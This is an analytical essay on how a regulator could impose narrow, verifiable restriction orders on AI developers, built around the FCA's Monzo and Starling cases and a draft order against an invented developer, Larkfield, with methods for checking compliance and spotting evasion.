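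Starling discovered the first breach itself in July 2022, ten months after the restriction began. A control had not updated correctly, which had let 294 people open accounts after the bank had expelled them over financial crime. Staff fixed the fault within a day but didn't tell the FCA until the following month. By December a wider review had found thousands more accounts. The bank then introduced daily checks, and breaches fell sharply, but it didn't report a month without one until April 2024.

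Haste was a larger cause of the breaches at Monzo. The bank failed to apply its new checks to applications already in progress, and it accepted applicants whose devices were linked to at least two other customers. A law firm that reviewed the breaches found that the speed of the change had severely weakened testing. It also thought Monzo should have asked the FCA about unclear provisions rather than interpreting them itself. In February 2021, after its first reported breach, Monzo told the FCA it had found no systemic problem. More breaches followed, and a full review that year found others.

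These cases show that a firm willing to comply with a clear restriction can still breach it thousands of times. They don't show how often firms break such limits, because the FCA fines only those that do. The FCA acknowledged in Monzo's case that it generally relies on firms to ensure their own compliance, so breaches are likely to go undetected if firms don't look for them.

The size of the fines matters too. The FCA's usual formula would have charged Monzo about £0.8 million for breaching the restriction, less than a fifth of the £4.5 million the bank earned from the affected accounts. The FCA added £10 million, partly so that firms would not conclude that growth was worth the penalty. (Monzo then received a 30% discount for settling.)

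### An order against an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented developer, sells two models, Lark 4 and Lark 4 Mini. It has 60,000 API customers and opens about 5,000 new API accounts a week. In March, a software update stopped suspicious API requests from reaching the staff who review them, and nobody noticed for seven weeks. Meanwhile, criminals with anonymous accounts used the models' live browsing to find targets for fraud. The regulator might write:

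| Subject | Draft clause | Number that shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | Larkfield reviews every request flagged during the seven-week gap within 30 days | Requests from the gap still waiting on day 30: 0 |
| Models | The order covers Lark 4, Lark 4 Mini and any model that matches either on the regulator's fraud test | Covered models missing from Larkfield's weekly list: 0 |
| Routes | It applies to the app, the API, cloud marketplaces, resellers, staff and contractors | Share of the models' total traffic that Larkfield can assign to a listed route: at least 99% |
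| New accounts | From noon on day 1, Larkfield opens or reopens no API account until it has checked the owner's identity | Accounts opened or reopened without a completed check: 0 |
| Browsing | From noon on day 2, Larkfield fetches no live web pages for customers | Pages fetched for customers: 0 |
| Fallback | Existing customers keep all other features, including questions about documents they upload | Existing API customers in good standing who still have access: at least 99% |
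| Responsibility | One named executive answers for compliance, and all staff who work on sign-up, browsing or monitoring receive the order | Those staff who have confirmed reading it by day 3: 100% |
| Reports | Larkfield sends these counts weekly and reports any breach within 48 hours of finding it | Longest time from discovery to report: 48 hours |
| Ending | The order ends when monitoring catches at least 180 of 200 planted requests in each of two outside tests | Planted requests caught in each test: at least 180 |
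| Review and expiry | The regulator reviews the order on day 60, and it lapses on day 75 unless the regulator renews it with fresh reasons | Days in force without a renewal: no more than 75 |

The first clause is needed because the account and browsing limits do little about criminals who opened accounts before the order, and Larkfield can find some of them only by reading what its staff missed. The browsing clause also leaves a gap because customers can still connect their own browsers, although Larkfield's repaired monitoring would show what they ask the model to do with those browsers.

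A monitor that falls short of the required catch rate is less likely to pass a larger final test. With 200 planted requests, a monitor that really catches 85% would pass a single test less than 3% of the time. If the regulator planted only 20 requests and required it to catch 18, the same monitor would pass about 40% of the time.

If Larkfield has passed one test and narrowly failed the other on day 60, the regulator could let the repaired system handle part of the traffic, as the FCA did with Monzo. In December 2021, the FCA let the bank use an improved risk assessment for half of new personal applications, and it extended this to all of them in June 2023. Easing a limit for half the applicants leaves the other half for comparison.

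Larkfield could miss one of the numbers by accident, and the order should treat a breach the company reports more gently than one it hides. For example, the order could close API sign-up completely after a hidden breach until an outsider has checked the system. Fines alone would come too late. The FCA took 14 months from opening the Starling case to reaching an outcome, which it considered fast compared with the average of 42 months for cases it closed in 2023/24.

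### Checking the numbers

Most of the numbers come from Larkfield, and a number can look reassuring because the system that produced it is faulty. Starling's automated system for checking individual customers against the UK sanctions list produced no alerts from July 2022 to the end of January 2023. Because of a configuration mistake, it had been checking them against only 39 of the 3,088 names on the list since 2017. A regulator that saw only the number of alerts could not have told whether the system was faulty or no customers were on the list.

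The regulator can check Larkfield's browsing count with a web page that nobody else knows about. It opens an ordinary customer account, asks Lark 4 to read the page, and checks the page's log. A visit from Larkfield's servers proves that browsing still works, regardless of the weekly report. The regulator can also try to open accounts with missing or forged identity papers. If Larkfield lets through 5% of such attempts, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of exposing at least one failure. The attempts should cover every access route, because a check on the main website may be missing from a cloud marketplace.

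Sampling logs can reveal violations that test accounts miss. If the regulator picks 300 of a week's 5,000 new accounts at random and finds that each had a proper identity check, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 50 of the 5,000 (1%) lack one. The regulator has to draw the sample itself. It also has to compare Larkfield's account list with billing records, because the sample can't include accounts missing from the list.

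Even a small sample might have caught Starling's breaches. The barred customers came to about 1.4% of the 3.6 million customers the bank had in 2023. If that share of customers were breaches, a random sample of 300 would have a 98% chance of including at least one. That chance would have been lower in the first months, before the breaches had accumulated, and higher if the sample covered only new accounts.

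Outside auditors can judge things that can't be counted, such as whether reviewers understand the requests they read. But an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. The California experts suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, and that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. For a narrowing order, the regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer for the audit.

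Employees often know about a breach before anyone outside the company, but they can report it only if they know the restriction exists, and Starling's engineers didn't. The clause on staff in Larkfield's order also enables staff to report breaches. The California proposals would extend existing whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom AI developers use in large numbers.

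### Signs of evasion

People who can't open a Larkfield account will try to get access through someone who already has one. The first sign is a rise in use on some accounts, but the average across all accounts may hide it. Suppose Larkfield's 60,000 API customers send 1,000 requests a day on average, and 200 of them start selling access and send 50,000 each. The average rises by only about 16%, which could be mistaken for normal growth. A count of accounts whose use has grown at least tenfold since the order began would include all 200.

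Some of those accounts will have honest explanations, such as a shop preparing for its busiest season. A reseller, though, usually sends requests around the clock, in many languages and on unrelated subjects, much like the relay account that Anthropic traced to more than a dozen customers. The regulator can also buy access from a suspected relay, send a distinctive sentence through it, and have Larkfield find the account it arrived from. Larkfield can then close that account, and the time the search took shows how well the company can trace a request.

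Another sign is a burst of related accounts, such as 30 opened by one person with the same device, payment card or address. Monzo's controls against this were weak before the FCA's restriction. An independent reviewer found that the bank had signed up 4,213 active customers more than once, including 36 more than four times. Some applicants gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their address. Larkfield could report how many devices and cards are attached to more than three accounts. The three-account limit needs exceptions, because the members of a university laboratory may share one computer.

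The developer itself may evade the order by interpreting it narrowly. Larkfield might stop opening accounts but let existing customers create unlimited keys for other people, or it might reopen dormant accounts and say they aren't new. At Monzo, reopened accounts were among those that missed some of the checks. The regulator should therefore track the number of keys per account as well as the number of accounts.

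The timing of sign-ups also reveals evasion. If Larkfield announced the identity checks a week ahead, people who wanted to avoid them would sign up that week. To prevent this, the regulator could make the clause take effect within a day, or apply it to every account opened since the announcement. If API sign-ups fall after the order while sign-ups through one cloud marketplace triple, customers have probably found a route with weaker checks.

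### Automatic or discretionary restrictions

A legislature could fix the restriction in advance, as American law does for banks whose capital falls below a set level. For example, the law could freeze new API accounts at any developer whose monitoring fails for more than seven days. Developers would know the penalty for a failure, which would give them a reason to keep a spare monitor running, and none could persuade a friendly official to waive it. But the freeze would apply to a translation service after a harmless eight-day failure, and not to the developer of the strongest hacking model on the market after a six-day one.

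An official with discretion can tell these two cases apart but may act slowly. The FCA raised concerns with Monzo in June 2020 and had the restriction in place by 5 August. It wrote to Starling about similar concerns on 11 March 2021 and restricted the bank more than six months later, on 17 September. The FCA restricted Monzo nine days before formally requiring the outside review, but it ordered Starling's review first and imposed the restriction after seeing the findings.

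The FCA had better evidence when it restricted Starling, but the bank could keep taking high-risk customers until then. Acting earlier leaves a firm less time to prepare, and Monzo's hurried introduction of the restriction contributed to its breaches.

Fixed rules suit the first days after a failure, when officials know little, and discretion suits later decisions. For example, a developer's monitoring failure could trigger an automatic 14-day freeze on new accounts. To extend the freeze or impose anything harsher, the regulator would have to write an order like Larkfield's. It could waive the freeze only by publishing its reasons, so that competitors and journalists could check for favouritism.

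### Emergency orders followed by a hearing

Some dangers arise without any triggering event that a legislature could have foreseen. The regulator must then either restrict the developer before hearing its side or let the danger continue until the hearing.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that the proposal would let officials issue an emergency order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened. California does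 not have this power now and would need legislation to create it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that Anthropic told Newsom the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Leaving the decision to a judge protects a developer from a hostile official, but the judge may need days to understand the technical evidence. As a compromise in urgent cases, American federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days.

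A regulator should need less evidence to impose a restriction that costs less. Suppose a suspected danger, if real, causes $5 million of harm a day. A halt prevents all of that harm but costs customers $4 million a day whether or not the danger is real, so it is worth imposing before a hearing only if the danger is at least 80% likely to be real. Closing sign-up and switching off browsing might cost $200,000 a day and prevent half of the harm, or $2.5 million a day, which makes them worth doing if the danger is more than 8% likely to be real.

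In this example, the narrow order is a better choice than the halt at every level of certainty, because the halt adds $3.8 million in daily costs to prevent another $2.5 million of harm. The halt would be better for a model that might help someone release a disease, because the harm would be far larger than the cost of any halt. For most other failings, the low threshold is a strong argument for letting a regulator impose a narrow restriction first and argue about it afterwards.

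The hearing has to follow quickly, or the developer may settle to get its product back before anyone has tested the evidence. A ten-day deadline would have required a hearing on the June order by 22 June, eight days before the government lifted the last controls. Someone other than the official who signed the order should preside, and the regulator should have to prove its case, because it acted before the developer could reply. The order should lapse after 14 days if no hearing has taken place.

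A regulator could also defeat the time limit by issuing one emergency order after another. The law should therefore allow a second order only on evidence that officials did not have when they signed the first.
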